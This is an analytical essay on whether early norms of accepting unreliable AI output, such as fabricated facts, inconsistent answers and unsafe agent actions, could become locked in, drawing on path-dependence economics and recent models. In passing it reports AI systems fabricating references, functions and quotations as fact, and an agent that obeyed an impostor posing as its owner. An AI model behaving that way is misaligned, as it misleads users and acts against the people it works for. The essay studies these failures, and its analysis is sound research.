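# Can early deployment norms lock in tolerance for unreliable AI behaviour?

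## What it means for tolerance of errors to become locked in

AI systems make mistakes, and the people around them adapt. Users learn which answers to check and which to accept without checking. Firms add disclaimers or correction steps, and lawmakers write rules that assume some rate of error. Much of this adaptation began with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, which invented facts far more often than their successors do. The question is whether these habits and rules will persist and make it harder for people to demand reliable systems later, when someone could build and sell them.

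Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should, including how often and how badly it errs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides it into four parts. Consistency means the same task gives the same result when repeated, and robustness means the result holds when the wording changes or a tool fails. Predictability means the system is right when it is confident. Safety covers how often it breaks a constraint and how much harm follows. For systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability, roughly whether people can undo a failure and keep control of the system.

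Tolerance is the error rate that a user or firm accepts, or a rule allows, without the system being refused, corrected or penalised. It can change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) treats tolerance as a threshold of quality that an answer must reach, and reports that people voting blind grew harsher on unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. A deployment norm is a widely shared expectation about how a firm may release a system and how others should use it. One familiar example is "the user must check the output", which makes the user responsible for verification, meaning a person's or firm's own checking of an AI output before relying on it.

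The remaining terms come mostly from economics. Path dependence is the way earlier events limit or steer later choices. The economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David made the idea famous in the 1980s. Path dependence can result from increasing returns, where a choice becomes more attractive as more people make it, or from switching costs, which are whatever a user or firm must spend or give up to change product, workflow or standard. Lock-in is a narrower term for a state that persists because leaving it has become expensive or difficult, even though a better and feasible alternative exists.

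### Which errors, and how common they still are

The errors in question are fabricated facts, inconsistent answers, and unsafe actions by agents, which are AI systems that send email, run code, or buy things on a person's behalf.

A fabricated output, often called a hallucination, is false content that a model presents as fact. In code, this can be a call to a function that doesn't exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models and found that even the one with the lowest fabrication rate invented methods for a standard programming library. The largest models added version numbers and quotations from manuals to their inventions. Scientific papers also contain fabricated references. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025.

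Inconsistency is harder to notice, because any single answer may be fine. A model can solve a task and then fail it on the next attempt, or fail a near-copy of it. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the title of a report on chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes this inconsistency. An agent's error is an action, which someone may have to undo. Bau Lab (2026) documented an agent that mistook an impostor for its owner and did as the impostor asked. As *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out, most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, so an average error rate can look acceptable while hiding the catastrophic ones.

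All of these flaws persist in the models of late 2026, but to very different degrees. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and found that 44% of the effects had largely vanished and another 34% had weakened. Fabrication has become much less common. In a 2023 study, ChatGPT made up 55% of the works it cited in short literature reviews. Recent models given the same prompts rarely make up any, though models still invent the names of software packages and fabricate in niche subjects. On the factual-recall test in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the most accurate model answers 68% of questions correctly, and on the rest it either admits ignorance or gets something wrong. Inconsistency shows up even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis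 et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in families of four close variants. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all sixteen attempts at a family right, four at each prompt. The best of them on this stricter measure, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. These are not everyday error rates, because the exam includes only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and human raters scored 90.8% on a single try. For agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reported only small gains in reliability over 24 months of model development, but it came out in February 2026, before any of the models in that exam.

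### Three situations that look alike

People adapt to such errors through their habits, workflows and rules. A daily user stops noticing the small print that warns of mistakes. This is habituation, a weaker response to a warning or error after repeated exposure. An insurer that once had two people read every letter rewrites its procedure to use one person and a drafting tool. A legislature sets an accuracy standard for new products but gives those already on the market a legacy exemption, often called grandfathering.

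None of this is lock-in yet. Suppose an observer finds that a firm tolerates a 4% error rate, and that it still tolerates the same rate a year later. There are at least three possible explanations.

The firm may be right. Reasonable acceptance means tolerating errors because the benefit of using the system outweighs the harm from errors and the effort of checking for them, and it ends when that is no longer true. Someone who uses a chatbot to brainstorm names for a boat has no reason to mind an occasional bad suggestion.

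The firm may instead be slow to adjust. The quantities have changed, a better tool is on sale, and the firm is going to switch, but its contract runs until March and the IT department wants to test the replacement first. The delay does some harm while it lasts, but it will end without intervention.

Or the firm may be stuck, with a better alternative in reach and the cost of leaving holding it where it is.

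Tolerance of errors is locked in when it depends on people's experience with earlier, worse systems and persists after a more reliable option becomes feasible and affordable. If the same people would accept the same error rate today without that experience, their tolerance is reasonable acceptance, however old it is. If they would not, but the tolerance fades once the better option arrives, the firm was adjusting slowly.

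"Affordable" here must mean worth the price to a buyer who is starting fresh. If the price included the cost of leaving the old system, most lock-in would disappear by definition, because that cost is what keeps buyers on the old system.

This test is hard to run because researchers cannot erase a firm's experience with the chatbots of 2023. They have to find a substitute for comparison, such as similar firms that started after the better tool arrived. They also cannot distinguish slow adjustment from lock-in by observing firms at only one point in time. Where no more reliable option exists yet, as may be true of some jobs that firms now hand to agents, the second question has no answer, and it is too early to call the tolerance locked in.

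### An invented office

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an office summarises 10,000 documents a year and adopts a tool that gets 4% of the summaries wrong, or 400 a year. A second reader, who used to check every summary at a cost of £50,000 a year, would catch about 300 of these errors. The documents are internal memos, and a bad summary wastes perhaps £10 of someone's time. The office rightly drops the second reader, because catching those errors would save only about £3,000 a year.

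Two years later, a new tool comes out with an error rate of 1 in 100. It would prevent 300 errors a year, as many as the reader used to catch. It costs £6,000 a year more than the old tool. It also needs a new workflow, which would cost this office £40,000 in rewritten templates, retraining and weeks of slower work. A new office would not pay this £40,000, because it has no old workflow to replace and finds either tool equally easy to set up. Assume that both offices expect to keep a tool for three years. Whether the existing office should switch then depends on how much an error costs.

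| Cost of one error | Yearly gain from the new tool, after its higher price | What a newly founded office buys | What the existing office gains or loses by moving, over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | −£3,000 | the old tool | loses £49,000 |
| £50 | £9,000 | the new tool | loses £13,000 |
| £200 | £54,000 | the new tool | gains £122,000 |

If each error costs £10, users who keep the tool that errs four times as often are reasonably accepting its errors, because a newcomer with no experience of either tool would also choose it.

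At £50 the newcomer buys the better tool and the existing office does not. Nobody in the existing office is being foolish. Moving really would lose it £13,000. But the only thing that separates it from the newcomer is a workflow it built around the earlier tool, and this is lock-in in its pure form. With these numbers it covers a definite range: a newcomer prefers the new tool once an error costs more than £20, while the existing office should move only above about £64. Between those two figures, history alone decides how many errors the office lives with. (Whether an outsider should want to push the office out of that range is a further question. The £40,000 is a real cost, and somebody would have to pay it.)

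At £200 the move pays for itself in about nine months. An office that switches when its current contract ends was adjusting slowly. If it is still using the old tool three years later, the £40,000 can't be the whole explanation, because switching would have earned it back several times over. A likelier explanation is that nobody knows the error rate any more, because the second reader also counted the mistakes. A manager who wants £40,000 for a new workflow then has no figure to put in the request. To get one, the office would have to pay someone to check again, an added cost of leaving that it created when it dropped the reader.

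The cost of an error can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. The office starts by using the tool for memos, finds it useful, and moves on to contracts, where each error costs £200. The former second reader would now catch £60,000 worth of errors for £50,000 and would be worth rehiring, but someone would have to redo the calculation to notice.

In another variation, a bad summary costs the office £10 and its clients £190. The office keeps the old tool because it doesn't pay for most of the damage. This isn't lock-in, because a new office with no history of using the tool would choose it for the same reason. Making the office liable for its clients' losses would change its choice, but helping it with switching costs would not.

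### The hypothesis in its plainest form

*AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy, argues that early habits with AI reinforce themselves in four steps. First, people experiment, usually on simple, low-stakes jobs such as drafting emails. Second, what seems useful becomes a habit, and the habit spreads to more complex decisions without a matching increase in oversight. Third, these routines begin to shape expectations and workflows, which makes other tools harder to adopt, whatever their merits. Fourth, organisations build processes and systems around the early practice, and status quo bias, the preference for the familiar option, keeps it in place even when something better comes along.

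The report called the next 6 to 18 months "a decisive period", which means the period ends by mid-2027. It also gave reasons to doubt that users will guard against errors themselves. People tend to stop searching once an answer looks plausible, as fluent text does. Many AI companies tell users to check the output, but the team knew of no test of whether these disclaimers work.

This argument is a useful hypothesis because each step could turn out to be false, but the evidence for it is thin. Its figures concern the speed of adoption. In a 2024 Microsoft survey, 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI, and 46% of those users had started within the past six months. This shows that habits form quickly, but not that they are hard to break. The rest of the support is analogy to the QWERTY keyboard, the data-sharing norms of early social media and the always-on smartphone, none of which is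 a case of people tolerating a product that gives wrong answers. The argument also extends beyond tolerance of errors to trust in AI, treating chatbots as people, and the effect of AI on thinking, and norms might become locked in for some of these areas but not others.

A typist who wants a better keyboard layout has to learn it, whereas an AI company can put a better model behind the same chat window overnight without the user having to learn anything new. Most of the flaws that Queen and Zou retested had faded or shrunk within fifteen months of publication, which is shorter than the longest version of the decisive period. For a person who only types questions into a chatbot, the case that habit leads to lock-in therefore looks weak. It looks stronger for things that a model update doesn't change: the procedure with one reader where there used to be two, the contract clause that makes the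 customer responsible for all checking, and the exemption in the statute.

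## Path dependence theory and the dispute over its evidence

The QWERTY keyboard, which the Behavioural Insights Team offered as a parallel for early AI habits, is the standard example of path dependence, a theory economists have argued about since the 1980s. According to the theory, people who each choose sensibly can together end up with the worse of two options and stay there. Critics doubt that this happens often, though few deny that it could.

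### How an early lead becomes permanent

W. Brian Arthur published his model in the *Economic Journal* in 1989, but he had worked it out years earlier. His *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) begins with an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers don't mind which side of the road they use, as long as others use it too. At first they drive on both sides. Then one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and soon everybody drives on it.

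In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old machines wear out. Half, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Both types also get more from a technology that many people have already adopted, because earlier use has improved it. Each buyer chooses the technology that is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

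Write a_R and b_R for what A and B would be worth to an R buyer if nobody had adopted either, and r for the value that each earlier adopter adds. With n_A adopters of A and n_B of B, an R buyer deserts A when

b_R + r·n_B > a_R + r·n_A

which rearranges to

n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R) / r

The left side is B's lead, and the right side is the strength of the buyer's preference for A divided by the value of one more adopter. By the same steps, an S buyer chooses A over B when A's lead exceeds (b_S − a_S) / s, where s is the value each earlier adopter adds for S buyers. An example with invented numbers illustrates how small these leads can be.

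| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B | Deserts the favourite when |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10, plus 2 per earlier adopter of A | 5, plus 2 per earlier adopter of B | B leads by more than 2.5, so by 3 |
| S | 7, plus 2 per earlier adopter of A | 10, plus 2 per earlier adopter of B | A leads by more than 1.5, so by 2 |

Suppose the first three buyers all happen to be S, and they take B. The next buyer is an R, for whom A is worth 10 and B is now worth 5 + 6 = 11. This buyer also takes B, and so does everyone afterwards, because each sale of B raises its value further above A's.

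Until one technology gets that far ahead, each buyer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. A needs a lead of 2 to take the whole market and B needs a lead of 3, so A's chance is 3/(2 + 3), or 60%. A is the better choice for the group, because if everybody used it, its average value would start at 8.5, compared with 7.5 for B, and the two would grow at the same rate. The buyers therefore have a 40% chance of ending up with the worse technology, even though none of them has made a mistake. Even when 60% of buyers are R, A's chance rises only to 81%, according to the formula that *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide, gives for unequal numbers of the two types.

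Intervening later requires a much larger subsidy. Just after those first three sales, a subsidy slightly above 1 would win the R buyer back to A. After twenty more sales of B, the subsidy would have to exceed 41.

Arthur got these results by making several assumptions. Buyers can't delay their purchase, switch technologies later or upgrade the version they bought. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to attract early adopters. The benefits of adoption also keep growing as more people adopt. Arthur noted that if these benefits level off, both technologies can survive.

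He also thought that the most common real case differed from his model. In that case, people adopt something that suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and their equipment have adapted to it. His examples include the 1950s programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. Tolerance of AI errors would fit this pattern, since much of it was sensible when it began.

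### The typewriter trials

Arthur mentioned the QWERTY keyboard in passing, but David (1985) made it famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, filed for a patent in 1867 on a typewriter whose typebars jammed when the typist struck keys in quick succession. The typist couldn't see the paper, so a jammed bar might print the same letter repeatedly before anyone noticed. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce jams, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873. Adoption was slow, and David estimates that there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s.

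Competitors soon built typewriters that didn't jam. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row, DHIATENSOR, contains letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began offering QWERTY too.

David explained this by the arrival of touch typing, which teachers developed on Remington's keyboard. A typewriter was now useful only with a typist who knew its layout, a condition he called technical interrelatedness. There were economies of scale, because each office that bought QWERTY machines gave typists more reason to learn the layout, and each typist who learned it gave offices more reason to buy the machines. The investment in learning a layout was also nearly irreversible. A manufacturer could rearrange its keys cheaply, but retraining a typist was expensive, and few employers would pay for a skill that the typist could take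 to another firm. Manufacturers therefore built machines to suit the layout typists already knew. David concluded that the market had settled on "the wrong system".

As evidence that QWERTY was the wrong standard, Paul David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival layout paid for itself within ten days. August Dvorak and a colleague had patented that layout in the 1930s.

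The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis tracked down a copy of the Navy report and concluded in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *Typing Errors*, their shorter article in Reason (1996), describes the experiment. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines, and after 83 hours their speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75%. Another 18 typists took further training on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the experimenters compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, while for the QWERTY group, where three typists had started at zero, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the starting scores was enough by itself to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to Earle Strong, a professor who later ran his own trial, Dvorak, who owned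 the patent on the keyboard, was in charge of the Navy experiment.

Strong's trial, for the US government's General Services Administration in 1956, favoured QWERTY instead. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak layout as they had on QWERTY. They then trained alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, who improved faster. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak's supporters object to this trial too, saying that Strong had a personal grudge against Dvorak and had publicly opposed new keyboards before the trial began.

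Even an impartial retraining trial would answer only part of the question, because it would measure how hard it is for experienced typists to switch. To test whether history alone keeps QWERTY in place, we need to know which layout beginners should learn. Dvorak did compare beginners, but he compared pupils at a university's laboratory school with pupils in ordinary high schools. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found a difference of a few per cent at most between the layouts. On this evidence, QWERTY might be slightly worse than Dvorak or no worse, which can't support the claim that markets hold people to badly inferior products.

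David's account of how the layout persisted is better supported than his account of the damage. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) found that the layout was about as good a solution to jamming, a serious but temporary problem, as its designers could have reached in 1873. The layout remained in use after the jams stopped. The *Reason* article, however, points out that rival machines were winning speed contests in the 1880s, and that resoldering a typewriter to another layout cost only $5 in the 1930s. Computer users can now change layout in software, but hardly any do, perhaps because Dvorak has little to offer or because they have already learned QWERTY.

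### Which kinds of persistence are mistakes

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, divided path dependence into three degrees.

- First-degree: an early choice persists and does no harm. Someone parts their hair on the left as a child and never changes.
- Second-degree: the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. People regret it, and leaving is costly.
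- Third-degree: a better arrangement is, or was, known and feasible, and people fail to take it. Only this is a remediable error.

By this standard, the hypothetical office that would lose £13,000 by switching to the more accurate tool makes no error by keeping its current one, even though it does so only because of its past. Similarly, Liebowitz and Margolis consider it efficient for a factory to keep running old machinery when new machinery costs too much. If the office couldn't have foreseen the better tool, it may regret its original choice but has no error to correct. Lock-in can therefore be real without giving anyone a reason to intervene.

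Lock-in becomes harmful when people would be better off changing, even after paying the full cost of the change. This is true of the office that would gain £122,000 by switching but doesn't know its error rate because it stopped counting errors, as long as counting them would cost less than the gain. It is also true of a hundred firms that would all benefit from demanding accuracy guarantees from their suppliers, if each is waiting for another to go first and somebody could cheaply bring them together.

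Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are rare, and they used one of Arthur's own examples to show why. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B improves faster with use. If all users share in the improvement, B is the better choice beyond 30 adopters. Buyers who know this and expect enough others to adopt B can choose it from the start. If nobody knows it, nobody has made an avoidable error. An error is remediable only if someone knows that B is better but fails to profit from that knowledge. The owner of B, for instance, could pay people to adopt early and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis treated A and B as two towns competing for 100 firms, and calculated that a landowner could afford up to 1,450 in inducements at A and up to 2,090 at B.

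The market for home video recorders shows that an early lead can collapse. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years with Betamax. Then VHS, a rival format with a longer recording time, arrived and began outselling Betamax within months.

They count the cost of getting everyone to move together as a cost of switching, so whenever coordination is expensive, staying put is efficient by definition. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020), in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, object that this makes path dependence marginal. The objection has some force, but the test is still the right one for policy, because it makes anyone who complains of lock-in say what they would do about it and what that would cost. The cost also depends on who acts, since a regulator or trade body may be able to coordinate a hundred firms for much less than the firms could themselves.

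The argument about owners applies to competing AI models, since a company with a more reliable one can give it away for a month to win customers. It doesn't extend to the expectation that users will check the output, because nobody owns that expectation and so nobody can invest in replacing it and collect the gains.

### From products to rules

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) wrote that claims of harmful lock-in in private markets lacked empirical support, but that outside markets "less is known". The political scientist Paul Pierson had begun to work on that gap. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the term path dependence only where each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive, so that turning back gets steadily harder. He illustrates it with an urn holding one red ball and one black. Someone draws a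 ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red balls settles at a level that could be almost anything and depends largely on the first few draws.

Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to this process. The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes the four features he later listed: the central role of collective action, the density of institutions, the use of political authority to increase inequalities of power, and the complexity and opacity of politics.

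There are four reasons to expect a rule to outlast a product. A dissatisfied customer can leave without anyone else's agreement, but someone who dislikes a statute must persuade many other people to change it, and it binds them all in the meantime. Other rules, contracts and insurance policies refer to the statute, so changing it means changing them too. Those who benefit from it may gain the money or standing to defend it. Its costs are also hard to see. If a law made users bear all the losses from AI errors, vendors would have less reason to count the errors, and a legislator who wanted to change the law might have no figures on them. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, adds that institutions rest on shared expectations, and that the codes people use to communicate inside an organisation resemble long-lived equipment.

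Rules also have an advantage over products because a legislature can move everybody at once, which no typist or typewriter maker could do. Sweden moved all its drivers from the left side of the road to the right in a single night in 1967. Pierson gives good grounds for expecting path dependence to be common in politics, but his argument does not establish how many existing rules are worse than a feasible replacement.

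### What a single history can prove

The typewriter dispute lasted so long partly because both sides could cite the fact that typists did not switch. David saw this as lock-in, while Liebowitz and Margolis saw it as a sign that the alternative wasn't worth having. In 2010 the management scholars Jean-Philippe Vergne and Rodolphe Durand criticized this kind of evidence more generally, arguing that researchers used "path dependence" for both a self-reinforcing process and the state it leaves behind, and then inferred the process from the state. But a practice can also persist because it works well, because powerful people protect it, or because nobody has thought about it. A historical case seldom rules out these explanations, since history ran only once. Vergne and Durand recommended more controlled methods, such as simulations.

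Raghu Garud, Arun Kumaraswamy and Peter Karnøe replied in *Path Dependence or Path Creation?* (2010). They agreed that scholars used the term inconsistently, but rejected the idea that people are carried along by accidents. They argued that people deliberately start and steer these processes, and that apparent lock-in is a temporary pause. Their theory is different, but it does little to solve the problem of proof.

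Sydow and colleagues, writing ten years later, defended a more modest version. They treat path dependence as the exception, and they want researchers to identify the feedback that produced it, such as people learning a routine, or gaining from a rule because others follow it. In their account, an organisation begins with open choices, feedback narrows them, and eventually the organisation can make only small variations. If circumstances then change, a pattern that served it well can become harmful, as happened to Kodak and Polaroid with digital photography. They too call for simulations and experiments, though they found that most research citing their earlier work still used historical cases.

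*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* proposes a stricter standard for researchers who have only one case to study. An event counts as critical only if it could easily not have happened and if it causally affected the outcome. Anyone claiming that "the disclaimers of 2023 made users careless" would therefore have to show what users would have done without the disclaimers, though the standard doesn't provide a comparison group of users who never saw one.

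Experiments can supply that comparison, and the best-known one went against the theory. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in 2009 whether people in a laboratory market would stay with an inferior product, and found no case in which they did. The result should lower confidence that an early lead is enough to keep people using an inferior product. It is weaker evidence about firms that have spent years training staff, and it is not evidence about statutes.

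### Where tolerance of AI errors fits

Tolerance for AI errors can rest on a habit, an office procedure or a law. These meet David's conditions to different degrees, so the conditions can be used to sort them.

Learning is the weakest source of lock-in. Someone who has used a model for a year has some idea of where it goes wrong, and that knowledge is worth less with a different model. But it also loses value whenever the vendor updates the model. In Arthur's terms, the benefit of learning probably levels off quickly, and when that happens, competing technologies can coexist.

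Coordination has little effect on private use, since one person's tolerating a bad recipe doesn't make it more attractive for a neighbour to do so. It may matter more between businesses. A supplier that guarantees its output takes on a liability that its rivals' contracts pass to the customer. If clients come to expect same-day replies because most firms have stopped checking, a firm that still checks will look slow. Only measurement can settle whether these pressures are strong enough to lock in a whole industry.

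The argument that sunk investment causes lock-in is stronger. Firms write templates around a tool's usual mistakes, train people to fix them, and dismiss the reviewers who used to catch other mistakes. They still lack those reviewers if they switch to a competitor's better model.

The condition that fits AI worst is that buyers cannot switch. Arthur's buyers can never change the version they first chose, whereas a person using a chatbot can try a rival the same day. Switching is harder for a firm that has built software around one model's quirks, or for someone whose agent has access to their email, calendar and bank account. Even so, lasting lock-in to one model seems unlikely, particularly as vendors can afford to subsidise new customers.

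Changing the model does not necessarily change the norm, however. An office can replace its tool in a day and keep the same staffing, contracts and habit of leaving the output unchecked. If the new tool makes fewer mistakes, that habit does less damage and may now even be the right one.

The same reasoning applies to a strict early norm. Suppose a regulator, alarmed by the chatbots of 2023, had required two people to read every AI-written summary. Firms would have hired the readers, training companies would have sold them certificates, and insurers would have made the second reader's signature a condition of cover. All of them would have had something to lose from repeal, even after the summaries became more accurate than the readers. In the invented office with harmless memos, a rule requiring a second reader would waste £47,000 a year, because the office would spend £50,000 on wages to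 prevent £3,000 of errors. The wasted money would cover the extra £6,000 a year for the more accurate tool several times over.

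## Models of why AI users and vendors might settle for low reliability

In Arthur's model, each adopter makes a technology more useful to the next. AI output could have the opposite effect, because if many people pass on answers they haven't checked, everyone else encounters more errors. Hila (2026) builds a theory of lock-in on this possibility in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*.

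### When everybody checks less

Hila describes five ways of using a chatbot. The most careful users challenge every answer and accept a conclusion only once they can justify it themselves. The least careful accept answers by default and look again only when an error is obvious. People change their approach according to how competent the system seems, how many errors they notice and how much work checking takes. Those who mainly want to get a lot done tend to drift into accepting answers by default. They then notice few errors because they aren't looking for them, so they have little reason to start checking again.

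To get from one user to a whole population, Hila modifies Arthur's payoff. The value of delegating work to an AI without checking becomes

U = P(n)/C + r·n

where n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of their results, C is the effort they spend, and r is the gain from each person who works the same way. In Arthur's model only the r·n part changes as more people adopt. In Hila's, P falls as n rises, because undetected errors spread and people who no longer check lose the ability to judge results.

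Hila gives no numbers, and no formula for the people who do check, so the following example uses invented ones. A hundred analysts use each other's work. An analyst who checks everything produces work of quality 10 with an effort of 2. An analyst who delegates makes an effort of only 1, but the quality of unchecked work starts at 10 and drops by 0.06 for each analyst who delegates. Everyone also gains 0.03 for each analyst, including themselves, who works the same way, perhaps because clients and colleagues get used to that pace.

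| | Payoff from checking | Payoff from delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else checks | 8.00 | 9.97 |
| Everyone else delegates | 5.03 | 7.00 |

An analyst gains 1.97 by delegating, whatever the others do, because the analyst keeps all of the saved effort while the loss of quality falls on everyone who delegates. So all hundred delegate and get 7 each, although they would get 8 each if they all checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Hila assumes this order of payoffs rather than deriving it from the formula.

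With these numbers, everyone ends up stuck in the worse outcome only if each delegating analyst lowers quality by between 0.05 and about 0.08. If the loss were 0.04 instead of 0.06, the analysts would get 9 each by all delegating, and they would be right to stop checking. A better AI system that reduced the loss to 0.04 would therefore end the trap without anybody changing their behaviour. If the loss were more than about 0.08, some analysts would go back to checking. Hila has no data on where real workplaces fall, so the model shows that such a trap can exist, but not how often it does.

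Hila expects people who see their colleagues producing more and more to infer that those colleagues are delegating work to AI, and to feel pressure to do the same, whereas an open discussion about acceptable use creates commitments that people feel bound by. For small teams, Hila uses a different game, in which members do best by matching each other. Nobody gains by being the only one to stop disclosing AI use and recording where information came from, or by being the only one to start. A conversation can move such a team from nobody doing this to everyone doing it, which is the better arrangement.

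Communication helps less in the prisoner's dilemma, because an analyst who promises to check still gains 1.97 by breaking the promise. Institutions can change that payoff through audits, disclosure rules and penalties. An employer who catches one unchecked piece of work in ten would need a penalty of about 20, twice the value of the office's best work, to make checking worthwhile. Hila expects these measures to reduce free-riding but not end it.

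*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) gives another reason why individuals may be unable to leave a poor arrangement. In its running example, doctors use software that writes up consultations. A doctor who reorganises a clinic around the software bears the disruption alone while the booking system still runs on the old template, so partial use is stable even when everyone would gain from reorganising. The model covers how fully doctors adopt AI, not how much error they accept. But it suggests a way out, since any period in which enough doctors reorganise at once permanently makes it easier to try again. That result depends on Ercole's assumption that clinics forget their old ways and never relearn them.

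### When the customer cannot leave

The analysts in Hila's dilemma could start checking tomorrow if the others did. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, consider a firm that has built its work around one vendor's AI and would find it expensive to move. Their model runs in this order:

1. The rules are in place before anyone acts. They set how open to inspection a system must be before a firm will buy it, how large the penalties are, and how much independent auditors can find. The cost of switching vendors is also fixed.
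2. The vendor chooses how open its system will be and how much effort to put into preventing harm, which Burnat and Davidson call mitigation.
3. The deploying firm sees both choices. It buys the system if it is open enough, and decides how closely to monitor it.
4. Harm either happens or doesn't. If there is usable evidence of it, the regulator penalises the vendor. The regulator makes no choices of its own and simply applies the rules.

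The deploying firm monitors because evidence of harm helps it recover some of its losses, either by claiming compensation or by threatening to leave. If leaving is expensive, the threat is weak, so the evidence is worth less and the firm collects less of it. Burnat and Davidson model this by dividing the share of losses the firm can recover by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost. A switching cost of 1 halves that share, and a switching cost of 9 reduces it to a tenth.

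Less monitoring means less evidence, so the vendor expects fewer penalties and puts less effort into mitigation. The vendor also never makes its system more open than the minimum, because extra openness attracts no customers and produces evidence against the vendor. The result is what Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance, in which the vendor meets the paperwork requirements but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

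In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing, and each unit of mitigation lowers it by the same amount. They set the minimum openness to 0.2 and the costs, penalties and sensitivities to 1. Monitoring (m) and mitigation (e) then have to satisfy two equations at once:

m = (0.6 − e)/(1 + s) × exp(−0.2 − m)

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m)/(1 + m) + Δ

In the first equation, the firm monitors more when more harm is left to find and when switching is cheaper. In the second, the vendor mitigates more when the firm monitors more and when Δ, the strength of independent audits, is higher. If the second equation gives more than 0.6, the vendor stops at 0.6 because no harm remains to prevent.

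| Setting | Switching cost (s) | Independent audit (Δ) | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Combined reform | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Portability, which makes it easier for a firm to move its data and workflows to another vendor, cuts expected harm by about 27%. Adding a strong audit eliminates the rest, and the firm then stops monitoring because it has nothing left to find.

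The name "combined reform" is a little misleading, since the audit would be enough by itself. Burnat and Davidson prove that in this example an audit strength of about 0.42 brings harm to zero however high the switching cost is. Setting the switching cost s to zero in their equations, with no audit, still leaves expected harm at about 0.21. Lock-in therefore accounts for less than half of the 0.37 in the first row, and the rest arises because too little evidence reaches the regulator even when customers can leave freely. This fits their description of lock-in as amplifying the problem but not being necessary for it.

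Several of these results depend on Burnat and Davidson's formulas. Harm can reach exactly zero because each unit of mitigation removes the same amount of harm. If each unit removed only a fraction of the remaining harm, no finite amount of mitigation would eliminate it. Burnat and Davidson say that other well-behaved harm functions would preserve the mechanism but change the thresholds.

The link between switching costs and monitoring also depends on what monitoring is for. In the model, monitoring only produces evidence against the vendor, whereas the second reader in the invented office caught errors before they did damage. Lock-in could increase this second kind of verification, because a firm that can't leave its vendor will have to keep dealing with the vendor's errors.

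The least realistic assumption may be that the firm can see how much mitigation the vendor has done but ignores this when deciding whether to buy. This stops a vendor from winning customers with a more reliable product. The model also has a single vendor and a single period, so it cannot show whether tolerance would outlast the arrival of a better rival. It does show that good paperwork and preventable harm can coexist while everyone acts sensibly. Burnat and Davidson describe the numbers as illustrative and do not estimate how common the situation is.

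### When customers leave after one bad answer

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models competition on reliability between firms that buy AI-generated answers and resell them to customers. Customers can't see how carefully a firm checks the answers, but they leave for good after the first fabricated one. Each fabrication therefore costs the firm everything that customer would have paid in future, which makes checking worthwhile. If future business is worth nothing to the firm, it does no checking.

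Firms also check more when more of their customers have a lot to lose from an error. In a numerical example, firms can use either a model that fabricates 20% of answers or one that fabricates 13% but costs six times as much. They choose the more expensive model once customers with high stakes make up about a quarter of the market.

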